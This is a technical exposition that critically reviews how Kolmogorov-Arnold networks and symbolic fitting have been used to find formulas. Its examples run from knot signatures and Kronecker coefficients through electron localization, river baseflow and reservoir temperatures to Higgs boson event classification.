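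$$\text{slope} = \mathrm{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$$

The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans. Half the slope is close to the signature. The stevedore knot has $\lambda = 3.93$ and $\mu = 0.72+1.02i$, which give a slope of 1.83, and its signature is 0. A more complicated knot, 12a52, has $\lambda = 27.72$ and $\mu = -1.28+0.51i$, which give a slope of −18.6, and its signature is −8. A linear model with the slope as its only input matched the large network's accuracy of 78%.

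The team conjectured that twice the signature $\sigma$ differs from the slope by at most a constant times the knot's hyperbolic volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, built counterexamples by twisting three strands of a knot around each other. Each full twist adds about 1 to the gap between $2\sigma$ and the slope, while the volume stays bounded. They then proved a weaker bound:

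$$|2\sigma - \text{slope}| < c\,\mathrm{vol}\cdot\mathrm{inj}^{-3}$$

The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}$, is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops, as it does in the twisted examples. Experiments suggest $c = 0.3$ may be enough. Lackenby lists the tendency to ignore outliers as one of the difficulties of machine learning in mathematics. Here a few specially built knots refuted a claim about all knots, though they would barely have changed a model's accuracy on ordinary ones.

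### A small KAN and an even smaller perceptron

Liu and colleagues gave the same problem to a KAN of shape [17, 1, 14]. Seventeen curves feed a single middle node, and 14 outer curves turn its value into a score for each possible signature. The network predicts the signature with the highest score. With six spline coefficients on each of its 31 edges, it has about 200 parameters. Liu and colleagues put the DeepMind network at about 300,000. The KAN's accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 78.0% for the DeepMind network.

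In a later note, they report that a group at Georgia Tech, in unpublished work, reached 80% accuracy with a multilayer perceptron of only 60 parameters. The DeepMind network was far larger than the task required, so its 300,000 parameters are not evidence that perceptrons need more parameters than KANs.

The two studies' accuracies may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues report 83.1% accuracy for the slope formula, while the linear model on the slope scored 78% in the DeepMind study. This gap of about 5 points, for the same geometric quantity, is larger than the 3.6-point gap between the two networks. A different set of knots, or a different rule for turning the slope into a signature, could explain it. The remaining argument for the KAN is that a reader can see from its curves which inputs matter.

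### The real part or the imaginary part

In the plot of the [17, 1, 14] network, the curve for $\mu_r$ was dark, those for $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ were faint, and the rest were almost invisible. A [3, 1, 14] KAN with just these three inputs reached 78.2%. DeepMind's attribution had picked out the same three inputs, but Liu and colleagues found that the signature depends mostly on $\mu_r$, whereas by their account the DeepMind team found that it depends mostly on $\mu_i$. They suggest that "subtle algorithmic choices" could be the reason. An independent rerun with automated model selection, described in cloud4scieng's *Explainable Deep Learning and Guiding Human Intuition with AI* (2022), also ranked these three inputs highest, but in a different order from DeepMind's.

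The order can differ because the methods measure different things. Shading reflects the size of an edge function, while DeepMind's score reflects sensitivity to small changes. The derivatives of the slope show how far sensitivity can depart from other notions of importance:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{slope}}{\partial\mu_r} = \frac{\lambda(\mu_i^2-\mu_r^2)}{(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{slope}}{\partial\mu_i} = \frac{-2\lambda\mu_r\mu_i}{(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)^2}$$

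For the stevedore knot, the partial derivatives of the slope with respect to $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ are 0.83 and −2.39, so the slope is almost three times as sensitive to $\mu_i$ as to $\mu_r$. But $\mu_r$ alone determines the slope's sign, because $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ are always positive. One knot cannot reproduce DeepMind's ranking, which averages over many knots and uses rescaled inputs, but it shows that $\mu_r$ can play a dominant role even when the slope is highly sensitive to $\mu_i$.

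Liu and colleagues trained models on one input at a time. Accuracy was 65.0% with $\mu_r$ alone and 43.8% with $\mu_i$ alone. As expected from the geometry, $\mu_r$ is the more informative input on its own, because a knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite $\mu_r$ but the same $\mu_i$, so $\mu_i$ alone cannot be used to tell the two apart.

Single-input tests cannot measure what an input contributes in combination with others. Suppose the target is the sign of $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and equally often positive and negative. Either input alone gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while both together give 100%. Similarly, the effect of $\mu_i$ on the slope depends on the sign of $\mu_r$.

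The opposite test, which removes one input and retrains, can also mislead when inputs are related. The area of the parallelogram, $\lambda\mu_i$, is at most twice the knot's volume. A knot with a large $\lambda$ and a moderate volume must therefore have a small $\mu_i$, so $\lambda$ gives a model trained without $\mu_i$ some information about it. A small loss of accuracy would not show that $\mu_i$ is absent from the true relation. Both parts of $\mu$ appear in the slope, and there is no single answer to which one matters more.

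### Six formulas for the signature

To find out how the three inputs combine, Liu and colleagues trained KANs to predict the signature as a number and had software replace each curve with a named function. They compared the resulting formulas with the slope. In this table, an $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match.

| Formula | Origin | Test accuracy | $R^2$ with signature | $R^2$ with slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
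| A | the slope, found by mathematicians | 83.1% | 0.946 | 1 |
| B | [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| C | [3, 1, 1] KAN | 71.9% | 0.871 | 0.934 |
| D | [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% | 0.947 | 0.997 |
| E | [3, 2, 1] KAN, refitted as a fraction | 82.8% | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| F | one [3, 1] KAN divided by another | 77.8% | 0.925 | 0.977 |

Formula B comes from a one-layer KAN, whose additive form cannot express the slope. When $\mu_i = 1$, raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 8 increases the slope from 2 to 4 if $\mu_r = 1$, but decreases it from −2 to −4 if $\mu_r = -1$. In a sum of separate curves, the same change in $\lambda$ must always add the same amount. The best curve for $\lambda$ is therefore a compromise between the two cases and does not show the effect of $\lambda$ in either.

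The outer curve in formula C does not solve this. When $\mu_r = 0$, the slope is zero for every $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$, so the outer curve would have to be flat at zero over the whole range of sums that these two inputs produce. A slightly positive $\mu_r$ moves the sums only a little, so many would still fall in that range and give zero, although the true slope is positive. The [3, 1, 14] classifier also passes its inputs through one node and still reached 78.2% accuracy, so good accuracy does not require the right combination of inputs.

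With a second middle node, the KAN yields formula D, which agrees with the slope at an $R^2$ of 0.997 and predicts the signature slightly more accurately than the slope does. But formula D nests exponentials, sines, tangents and an arctangent, with more than twenty fitted constants, and nobody would recognize the slope in it. The logarithmic trick for division doesn't work here, because $\mu_r$ can be negative. Even for positive $\mu_r$, the denominator is a sum of squares that needs its own logarithm, so the natural construction takes three layers, one more than any of these KANs had.

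Formula E does resemble the slope. With top and bottom divided by the same constant, so that the numerator matches the slope's, it is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2+0.74\,\mu_i^2+0.65\,\mu_i}$$

The formula gives 1.36 for the stevedore knot and −13.6 for 12a52, which are 0.74 and 0.73 times the slope. The extra term in $\mu_i$ and the unequal coefficients on the squares make little difference for these knots. However, Liu and colleagues obtained this formula by assuming that the answer was a Padé form, one polynomial divided by another. They knew the slope beforehand, and they acknowledge that KANs need such assumptions to reach the mathematicians' formula. A researcher who didn't know the slope would have had formula D and no particular reason to try a fraction.

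Formula F also has an assumed fractional form, with separate one-layer KANs for the numerator and denominator. It contains only $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, even though $\mu_i$ was available. Liu and colleagues cite it as further evidence for the importance of $\mu_r$, but the link between $\lambda$ and $\mu_i$ could also explain why leaving out $\mu_i$ reduced accuracy only modestly.

The accuracies of formulas A, D and E are within 1.2 percentage points of one another, too close to identify the right one. The slope stands out because it has a geometric meaning and led to a proof. But in the rerun by cloud4scieng, using half the slope to predict the signature gave a mean squared error of 0.86, against 0.37 for the trained model, so the inputs contain information about the signature that the slope leaves out.

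### Searching for relations without a target

The DeepMind team chose the signature as the target by hand. There are $2^{18}-2$, or 262,142, ways to divide 18 invariants into inputs and outputs, far too many to try. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for any relation of the form $f(x_1,\dots,x_{18}) \approx 0$, with the signature treated like any other variable.

The method turns this search into a classification task. Real knots are the positive examples. For the negative examples, they shuffled each invariant separately across the dataset, which keeps its distribution but breaks its relations with the others. A KAN of shape [18, 1, 1] learns to output 1 for real knots and 0 for shuffled ones. Its last curve is fixed as a narrow bell, $\exp(-s^2/2w^2)$, which is close to 1 only if the middle node's value $s$ is close to zero. Real knots must therefore satisfy

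$$g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_{18}(x_{18}) \approx 0$$

and the first-layer curves $g_i$ spell out the relation. In a test on six artificial variables that contained two separate relations, one seed led to the first and another seed to the second. One run may thus miss a relation that is plainly in the data.

The researchers trained 200 networks on the knot data, using 100 seeds at each of two penalty strengths, and sorted the results into three groups. One group linked the signature with $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, as in the earlier experiments. Because the slope is not a sum of separate curves, one for each variable, this group can show which variables are related but not the exact relation between them.

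Another group of related variables contained $\mu_r$, $\lambda$ and the volume $V$ of the cusp, the region next to the knot. All three curves looked like logarithms, so Liu and colleagues inferred $V = \mu_r\lambda$, which they described as true by definition. But the definitions used by Davies and colleagues give $V = \lambda\mu_i/2$, which has the imaginary part of $\mu$ in place of the real part. The formula $V = \mu_r\lambda$ cannot be right, because it would give the knot 12a52 a negative volume. The mistake is probably confined to this relation, since the slope formula needs the real part in its numerator and scored well on the same task.

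The remaining group linked the length of a short geodesic, a kind of loop, with the injectivity radius. The two curves were near mirror images, which suggested a linear relation. A scatter plot showed a bound instead, an inequality mathematicians already knew. The method can only express relations as equations, so the curves alone would have been misleading.

Liu and colleagues concede that they had "not discovered anything new yet". Recovering known relations is still a useful check that the method works. But relations that hold by definition are the easiest to find, because they separate real knots from shuffled ones almost perfectly. They could keep the method from finding weaker relations that would interest a mathematician.

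### Kronecker coefficients and the point where a curve crosses zero

Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, applied both attribution and KANs to another problem in pure mathematics. A partition of $n$ is a way to write $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers, such as 3 + 2 + 1 for 6. Partitions label the basic building blocks of the symmetries of $n$ objects. Combining two blocks gives a collection of blocks, and a Kronecker coefficient counts how often a given third block appears in it. The task is to predict from three partitions whether the coefficient is zero. No efficient general method for deciding this is known.

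As with the knots, the two methods disagreed about the inputs. Gradient attribution on an ordinary network favoured the first few and last few entries of each partition, while the KANs relied mostly on the first half. Here the researchers could explain the disagreement by noting that the entries are in descending order and add up to $n$, so either selection largely determines the rest. Models trained on either selection had accuracies in the mid-80s.

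They also trained a KAN of shape [1, 1], a single spline $f$, on one summary number. This number, the b-loading, measures how far a partition lies from the others on a scale from 0 to 100, and the input is the sum for the three partitions. The network outputs

$$\sigma(f(x)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the sigmoid function, and predicts a nonzero coefficient if the output is above 0.5. That happens exactly when $f(x)$ is positive. Values of 0.3 and 3 give different probabilities, 0.57 and 0.95, but the same prediction. The bends in the curve therefore have no effect on the predicted class unless they move the point where it crosses zero.

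Butbaia and colleagues found that every spline fell steadily over a wide range and crossed zero once, near the average b-loading. When they replaced the spline with the straight line $-x$, with $x$ measured from that average, accuracy stayed in the low 80s in percent. For $n = 14$, this line crosses zero at 72 and is right 83% of the time. A logistic regression that crosses at about 85 scored 84%. A separate formula search produced an expression of nested cosines and logarithms that changes class near 80 and is also about 83% accurate. The cosines have almost no bearing on the predictions, so interpreting them would explain little about the classification. Similarly, the knot classifier's prediction changes only where one of its 14 outer curves overtakes another.

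The b-loading allows at most about 85%, so no choice of curve could have done much better. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, exceeded 99% when given the full partitions, but nobody has yet worked out how they do it.

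## Electron localization and water resources: turning curves into equations

The knot formulas full of sines and arctangents came from symbolic fitting, a routine that replaces each learned curve with a named function. Researchers like symbolic fitting because they can publish, differentiate and debate the resulting equation, and because an exponential or a sine seems to offer a clue to the process behind the data. But the routine only compares shapes, and many functions have similar shapes.

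### How a curve gets a name

The software starts with a library of candidates such as $x^2$, $\sin x$, $\exp x$ and $\tanh x$. For one edge, it collects the inputs $x$ that arrive from the training data and the outputs $y$ that the edge function returns. It then fits each candidate $f$ in the form

$$y \approx c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

Here $a$ and $b$ stretch and shift the input, and $c$ and $d$ do the same for the output. Linear regression gives the best $c$ and $d$ for each $a$ and $b$, so Liu and colleagues search a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ only. The software ranks the candidate functions by $R^2$, the share of the curve's variation that a candidate reproduces, and can also favour simpler functions. The top-ranked function replaces the spline. Once every curve has a formula, the user trains the remaining constants on the original data.

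For the earlier example $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, this procedure returned $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$. Liu and colleagues advise users to watch the error during the last round of training. If it drops to the limit of the computer's precision, the formula is right. This test is convincing, but a formula fitted to noisy measurements can never pass it.

Without such a test, the choice rests on $R^2$, which can be nearly the same for very different functions. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the best parabola matches $e^x$ with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. But at $x=-3$, outside that range, the exponential is 0.05, while the parabola has turned back up to about 2.5. If the inputs run from −2 to 2, the parabola's best $R^2$ falls to 0.98, and the exponential is clearly the better fit. How well the routine can tell two functions apart therefore depends on how widely the inputs are spread.

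### A boundary with a known formula

Liu and colleagues tested symbolic fitting on a problem from quantum physics. An electron in a solid behaves like a wave that can extend through the whole material. Disorder can trap the wave in a small region, which physicists call Anderson localization. If all the electron waves are trapped, the material stops conducting. In some models, only some of the waves are trapped, and an energy boundary called the mobility edge separates them from the extended ones.

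The models in the test are chains of $N$ sites, with a potential that never exactly repeats in place of random disorder. If $\psi_n$ is the size of the wave at site $n$, the following number measures how far it spreads:

$$D = -\frac{\log \mathrm{IPR}}{\log N}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_n|\psi_n|^4}{\left(\sum_n|\psi_n|^2\right)^2}$$

A wave spread evenly over all $N$ sites has an inverse participation ratio (IPR) of $1/N$ and therefore $D=1$, while a wave confined to one site has an IPR of 1 and $D=0$. The KAN had to classify states as extended or localized from the energy $E$ and the physical model's settings.

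In the generalized Aubry–André model, the potential at site $n$ is

$$V_n = \frac{2\lambda\cos\theta_n}{1-\alpha\cos\theta_n}, \qquad \theta_n = 2\pi b n+\varphi$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength, $\alpha$ distorts its shape, $\varphi$ shifts it along the chain and $b$ is the golden ratio. Theory gives the exact boundary $\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0$.

A KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] classified 98.7% of states correctly. Its output rightly did not depend on $\varphi$, and almost all the other curves looked like lines or parabolas. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted the library of candidate functions to linear and quadratic ones. The resulting formula was about 99% accurate.

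Multiplying an equation like this by a constant does not move the boundary, so a comparison with the theory needs a common scale. The KAN's formula had a coefficient of 45.13 for $\lambda$. Dividing every term by 22.565 turns this into 2, as in the theory:

$$0.93\,\alpha E+2\lambda-2.41+0.07E^2+0.16\alpha^2+0.03E+0.04\alpha=0$$

The network recovers the product $\alpha E$ with nearly the right coefficient, but the constant is off by 0.41 and there are four extra terms. Because only lines and parabolas are available, the network has to build $\alpha E$ from squares, and the $E^2$ and $\alpha^2$ terms are probably left over because those squares don't fully cancel.

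A physicist could remove two of the extra terms without knowing the correct equation. Reversing the signs of both $\alpha$ and $E$ gives an equivalent model, in which every state has a counterpart with the same spread. The true boundary must respect this symmetry, but the terms $0.03E$ and $0.04\alpha$ change sign, so they cannot be part of its equation.

The case $\alpha=0$, where the true boundary is $\lambda=1$ at every energy, is a harder test. The KAN's formula gives a boundary of $\lambda=1.21$ at $E=0$ and $\lambda=1.04$ at $E=2$. A formula with errors this large can still classify 99% of states correctly if few sampled states lie between the two boundaries.

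Liu and colleagues suggest that a user might delete the small terms and round the coefficients to whole numbers. With $\lambda$'s coefficient set to 2, the constant 2.41 rounds to the correct 2. But a user who didn't know the theory could equally have set the coefficient of $\alpha E$ to 1. The constant would then be 2.59, and rounding it to 3 would move the boundary at $\alpha=0$ to $\lambda=1.5$. Refitting the constants after deleting terms would be safer than rounding.

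### What the human steps changed

The modified Aubry–André model lets electrons hop to distant sites, with a strength that falls by a factor of $e^{-p}$ per site. Its exact boundary is

$$E+e^p-\lambda\cosh p=0$$

Liu and colleagues describe the search for this formula through an imaginary user, Alice. Her first KAN, of shape [4, 2, 1, 1], reached only about 75% accuracy, so she moved to [4, 3, 1, 1].

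| Alice's step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train the [4, 3, 1, 1] KAN with splines | 98.4% |
| Let the software name all its curves | 97.1% |
| Instead, prune the spline KAN to [4, 2, 1, 1] | 97.7% |
| Make all curves lines or parabolas, except those for $p$ | 97.7% |
| Then set the curves for $p$ to cosh | 96.9% |
| Or set the curves for $p$ to parabolas | 95.4% |

The automatic formula contains a sine whose argument includes another sine and two arctangents, plus an exponential of a squared sum that includes another arctangent and a hyperbolic tangent. Nobody could recognize the theory in it, although its accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points below the theoretical boundary's 98.6%. The pruned network has the same shape as the first one but is far more accurate, so the first network was large enough and the failure was in its training.

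The later steps made the formula shorter, but the cosh was Alice's own idea. Her tests favour it over a parabola. However, a formula from the previous step, in which the curves for $p$ were automatically identified as a sine and a hyperbolic tangent, was more accurate than the one with cosh. Choosing by accuracy alone would have given the wrong functions. Even the final version with cosh contains squares of sums that do not appear in the theory.

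A learned curve can also be useful without being matched to a named function. In the mosaic model, where the potential acts only at regular intervals along the chain, Liu and colleagues fixed the curve for $\lambda$ as a straight line and trained the curve for $E$. The boundary then has the form $\lambda=h(E)$, so the learned curve is the boundary, and it closely matched the known one. Fixing one curve also removed the freedom to stretch or flip the other.

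### Testing candidates inside the network

The standard routine causes part of the trouble by choosing a function for each curve separately. A small mismatch on one edge changes the inputs to all later edges, so a function that fits its own curve well may still spoil the network's output. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, propose judging each candidate function by its effect on the whole model.

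Their greedy method starts with the edge that has the highest importance score in the software. It inserts each of 25 candidates in turn, trains the entire network for 100 steps, records the error on validation data and restores the network. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge. This takes 2,500 training steps per edge, compared with 200 for an ordinary training stage.

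A variant that needs less computation builds the choice into training. Each edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions, and a penalty pushes the weights towards a single function. The method narrows the list to ten candidates and then five, and the greedy search selects from those five.

Sovrano and colleagues compared these methods with the standard routine on ten equations from the Feynman collection, varying the network's width, the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. For the friction law $F=\mu N$, a simple product, the median squared error was 9.49 with the standard routine and 0.033 with the greedy method on the same kind of spline network. The error could also vary widely when only the seed changed. For another equation, the standard routine's error over three seeds averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the greedy method's averaged 0.74 with a standard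 deviation of 0.39.

Testing in context gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, the standard routine did best when the edges used smooth bumps called radial basis functions instead of splines, though on one of these the differences were not statistically significant. At the default settings, the variant that uses less compute failed in every run on two equations, probably because pruning removed good candidates before the weights had settled.

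These results show that the formulas predict more reliably, but the researchers did not score whether the formulas contain the right functions. Sovrano and colleagues point out that the right function is not always uniquely defined, because different functions can be indistinguishable over a limited range. They also switched off the preference for simple functions in their experiments, because when functions fit almost equally well, a hand-assigned simplicity score could lead to the wrong choice.

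### Training with named functions from the start

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, give every edge a dictionary of elementary functions, polynomials and waves, together with one spline. Each term has a gate that training can open or close. The training objective is

$$\tfrac12\log(\text{mean squared error})+\beta\,\frac{k\log n}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples for fitting, $k$ counts the parameters behind open gates and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A sine counts as one parameter and a spline in their real-data models as 15. With $\beta=1$ and 800 examples, a sine must therefore reduce the squared error by about 0.8% to be worth keeping, and a spline by about 12%. The spline remains available where named functions are not enough.

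They also define a symbolic fidelity score, the share of active curves that a short formula can match within a set tolerance. The table gives medians over 30 training runs for each method. In the table, a curve counts as matched if a sum of at most two simple functions reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99.

| Data | Test $R^2$, standard / gated | Parameters, standard / gated | Matched curves, standard / gated |
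|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.911 / 0.912 | 450 / 104 | 39% / 84% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 / 0.894 | 6,720 / 76 | 62% / 90% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 / 0.937 | 375 / 37 | 51% / 93% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 / 0.682 | 450 / 61 | 19% / 56% |

The gated networks are much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The score measures how easy the curves are to write down, so a high score does not mean that the formula is correct. On the test function $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$, one gated design had a median $R^2$ of only 0.80, although two-term formulas matched all of its active curves even at a much stricter tolerance.

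Bagrow and Bongard therefore also tested whether the whole model's predictions were physically plausible. Concrete normally gains strength as it cures, quickly at first and then more slowly. They varied the age of 181 concrete recipes and looked for predicted drops in strength of more than 1 megapascal. In the median run, the gated network predicted such drops for 8.8% of recipes and the standard network for 63.5%. The gated network also predicted superconducting temperatures below absolute zero for 2.65% of test materials, compared with 5.10% for the standard network. The two methods differ in their training objectives as well as their gates, so these comparisons do not show that named functions caused the improvement.

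In one concrete model, the path that contributed most to the rise in strength began with a curve made of a straight line plus two waves in the logarithm of age. Concrete does not strengthen in cycles, and the predicted strength only rises within the tested ages. The waves help to bend the curve, but they could turn it downwards at greater ages. In this case, the response of the whole model supports a physical reading better than the names of its component functions do.

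Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, go further and leave no spline at all. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a mixture of library functions, which training sharpens until one function remains. For $x^2$, the finished network kept a line followed by a parabola, and its predictions continued to follow $x^2$ outside the training range. For

$$\frac{\sin 3x}{1+x^2}+0.4\cos 5x$$

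it kept three sines, a parabola, a cosine and the function $1/(1+x^2)$, with an error of 0.8%. Faroughi and colleagues take these choices as a sign that the network captured the main components of the target. All the right names do appear, but the cosine is in the last layer and acts on the outputs of two sines. It can reproduce $\cos 5x$ only if those sines stay close to straight lines, so a list of the selected functions is weaker evidence than the full formula would be.

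### Baseflow and the case for a hyperbolic tangent

In hydrology, there is often no exact equation to recover. Liu, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Baseflow identification via explainable AI with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, studied 378 river catchments in the United States. Baseflow $Q_B$ is the part of a river's flow that seeps in from groundwater, while direct runoff $Q_D$ arrives soon after rain. The only input was the aridity index $A$, the amount of water the atmosphere could evaporate in an average year divided by the precipitation $P$. The best KAN had a single curve, which the software turned into

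$$\frac{Q_B}{P}=0.39-0.34\tanh(1.42A-0.82)$$

At $A=1$, about 21% of the precipitation becomes baseflow. With one input and one curve, there is nothing to stretch, flip or mix, so the curve is identifiable. The fits don't clearly favor one formula for it, however. Five functions fitted it with an $R^2$ between 0.9986 and 0.9993. In rising order, they were the exponential, cosh, arctangent, $x^4$ and tanh.

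Liu, Roy and colleagues argue that tanh suits the problem because, like the share of water that can evaporate, it has an upper and a lower limit. They associate the exponential with processes that run in one direction, such as radioactive decay. But tanh also runs in one direction, and a falling exponential also levels off. The ranking of fits does not support the argument either, since $x^4$, which has no upper limit, fitted better than the arctangent, which has two limits. The equation explains only about 74% of the variation between catchments, so a 0.0007 difference in how well two functions fit the curve provides no information about hydrology.

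The KAN equation predicted better than an older exponential formula. On held-out catchments, its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, was 0.741, compared with 0.432 for the older formula. The squared correlation with the data, which ignores errors in level and scale, was almost the same for both, at 0.744 and 0.733, so most of the gain came from correcting the level and scale. An exponential with freely fitted constants could probably have done the same, because it matches the KAN's curve almost perfectly, but the study tested the older formula only with its published constants.

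### Checks with limits and units

Limiting cases can test an equation where data are scarce. In an extremely wet climate, $A$ approaches zero, hardly any water evaporates, and baseflow and direct runoff must add up to the precipitation. In this limit, the KAN equation puts baseflow at 62% of precipitation. A simpler version, $0.757-0.724\tanh A$, predicts the held-out catchments almost as well, with an efficiency of 0.720, but gives 76%. Both values are possible, so using the limit to choose between them would require a matching equation for direct runoff. The older formulas include one, but they fail this test because they put baseflow and direct runoff at 40% each, which leaves a fifth of the precipitation unaccounted for.

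Liu, Roy and colleagues also fitted the yearly amounts of water, in millimetres, instead of the shares:

$$Q_B=47.13+1932.52\,e^{-1.42(A+0.29)^2}$$

$$Q_D=616.82-418.39\arctan(2.84A-0.87)$$

The second equation gives negative runoff, which is impossible, once $A$ exceeds about 3.9. At $A=5$ it predicts −9 millimetres a year. The first equation never falls below 47 millimetres, however little rain there is. Its bell curve peaks at $A=-0.29$, a value no climate can have, so only part of one side of the bell describes real rivers.

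A more serious problem is that the equations predict an amount of water from the aridity index $A$ alone. The index has no units, so the constants 47.13 and 616.82 must be amounts of water. If precipitation and potential evaporation both double, $A$ stays the same, and the equations predict the same flow from twice as much precipitation. The study reports that catchments with $A$ near 1 receive between 800 and 1,500 millimetres of precipitation a year. The first equation predicts 229 millimetres of baseflow for all of them, which is 29% of the precipitation in the driest and 15% in the wettest. The earlier equation for the share $Q_B/P$ does not have this problem.

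The equation for the amount of baseflow has an efficiency of 0.886, which the study presents as a 105% improvement over the older formula's 0.432. However, the older formula's score is for predicting baseflow as a share of precipitation, so the two scores are for different targets. Liu, Roy and colleagues acknowledge that amounts may be easier to predict but defend the comparison as informative. A direct comparison would multiply the predicted share by precipitation and score both equations on the same amounts.

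Their own checks were cross-validation and a test on a random fifth of the catchments, held out from training. This guards against overfitting to individual catchments, but it does not test the equations in a new region, because neighbouring rivers can fall on both sides of the split. They also tuned the random seed and kept the best one, without reporting how much the equation changed between seeds.

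### Water temperature in reservoirs

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reservoir Water Temperatures*, Suaza-Sierra, Moreno and colleagues (2025) used KANs to derive equations for water temperature at different depths in ten reservoirs in the Red River Basin, in the southern United States. With the average air temperature of the previous seven days as the only input, the $R^2$ was 0.84. With ten inputs it was 0.92, and most of the gain came from the first five. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.974. The KAN equations consist mostly of straight lines and ratios.

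The physical reasons are sound for lakes in general. Air temperature governs heat exchange at the surface, and water responds with a delay because it stores heat, which is why Suaza-Sierra and colleagues chose a seven-day average. Depth matters because deep water receives less sunlight and mixes less with the surface. However, the researchers used these reasons to select the inputs before training, and they added inputs to the KANs in the order of importance found with their best conventional model. Air temperature and depth are therefore prominent in the equations partly because of how the inputs were selected and ordered. Air and water also warm and cool with the seasons, so some of the 0.84 may come from the seasonal cycle. Testing a formula based only on the day of the year would show how much.

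To check the units, a reader first has to undo the scaling. The researchers scaled every variable from 0 to 1, so a seven-day air temperature of 20 °C becomes 0.61 and a depth of 10 metres becomes 0.33. Scaling makes it valid to add temperature and depth in one equation, but the constants depend on the warmest week and the deepest measurement in this dataset. If someone rescaled the inputs with data from a deeper lake, the old constants would no longer apply.

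The equations' behaviour outside the range of the data matters because the researchers chose inputs that are also available in climate projections up to 2100. A week warmer than any in the data has a scaled temperature above 1. A rising straight line would keep rising at the same rate there, while a ratio such as $1/(x-1.1)$ would grow without limit in magnitude as $x$ approached 1.1. Anyone who uses these equations for future climates should first check for such points.

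The test data consist of 30% of the temperature profiles, each a set of measurements at several depths at one place and time. Keeping each profile whole prevents neighbouring depths from appearing in both training and test data. But the researchers treated profiles from different places in the same lake on the same day as independent, so a test profile could be nearly identical to a training profile. They also never held out a whole reservoir, and 490 of the 674 profiles come from Lake Texoma. To test their stated aim of a framework that transfers across the region, they would need to leave out one reservoir at a time, derive the equation from the other nine and check whether it keeps the same form and stays accurate.

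## Higgs boson events: curves compared with likelihood ratios

When a one-layer KAN sorts data into two classes, each learned curve can be compared with a statistical target, even if nobody knows a formula for the process. If the features are independent within each class, the best curve for a feature is its log-likelihood ratio, which anyone can estimate from its histograms in the two classes. In *KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks?*, Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2025) compared learned curves with these ratios on simulated particle collisions. They posted a first version in 2024 and believe their work was the first to use KANs in particle physics.

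### One top quark or two

The task was to separate proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider that produce a Higgs boson with one top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, from those that produce it with a top quark and a top antiquark. Physicists can use both processes to study how the Higgs interacts with top quarks, but when the study came out, experiments had observed only the pair process. Pair events are a major background in the search for single-top events.

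These particles decay before they reach the detector, so the features describe what is left: two photons from the Higgs, electrons or muons, and jets, which are sprays of particles from quarks. Some of the 22 features are momentum components of single objects, and others combine several objects. No feature separates the classes well on its own, but several differ between the classes as physicists expect. Pair events have more jets, because the second top quark decays too. In single-top events, the leading additional jet tends to fly closer to the beam, so it has a larger absolute pseudorapidity, a measure of direction that is zero at right angles to the beam.

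Erdmann and colleagues simulated 100,000 events per class for training, 33,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. They replaced each momentum $p$ perpendicular to the beam with $\ln(1+p)$, then scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. The logarithm matters because each spline had only five grid intervals. If the largest momentum were 1,000 units, scaling alone would put every event below 200 in the first interval, while taking the logarithm first would spread those events over almost four.

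### The target for each curve

Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the probability densities of the features $x$ among single-top and pair events. With equally many events in each class, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an event is single-top:

$$P(\text{single}\mid x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x)+p_0(x)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right) $$

Here $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. If the features are independent within each class, each density is a product of one-feature densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

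$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\sum_{j=1}^{22}\log\frac{p_{1,j}(x_j)}{p_{0,j}(x_j)}$$

A one-layer KAN with a final sigmoid computes $\sigma(\sum_j\phi_j(x_j))$, which has the same form. Cross-entropy, the training objective, is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability. With enough data, each curve $\phi_j$ should therefore approach its feature's log-likelihood ratio, apart from constants that cancel in the sum.

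Suppose that 10% of single-top events and 20% of pair events have six jets. Having six jets then contributes $\log(0.1/0.2)=-0.69$. A jet direction that is three times as common among single-top events adds $\log 3=1.10$. The sum is 0.41, which the sigmoid turns into a 60% probability that the event is single-top.

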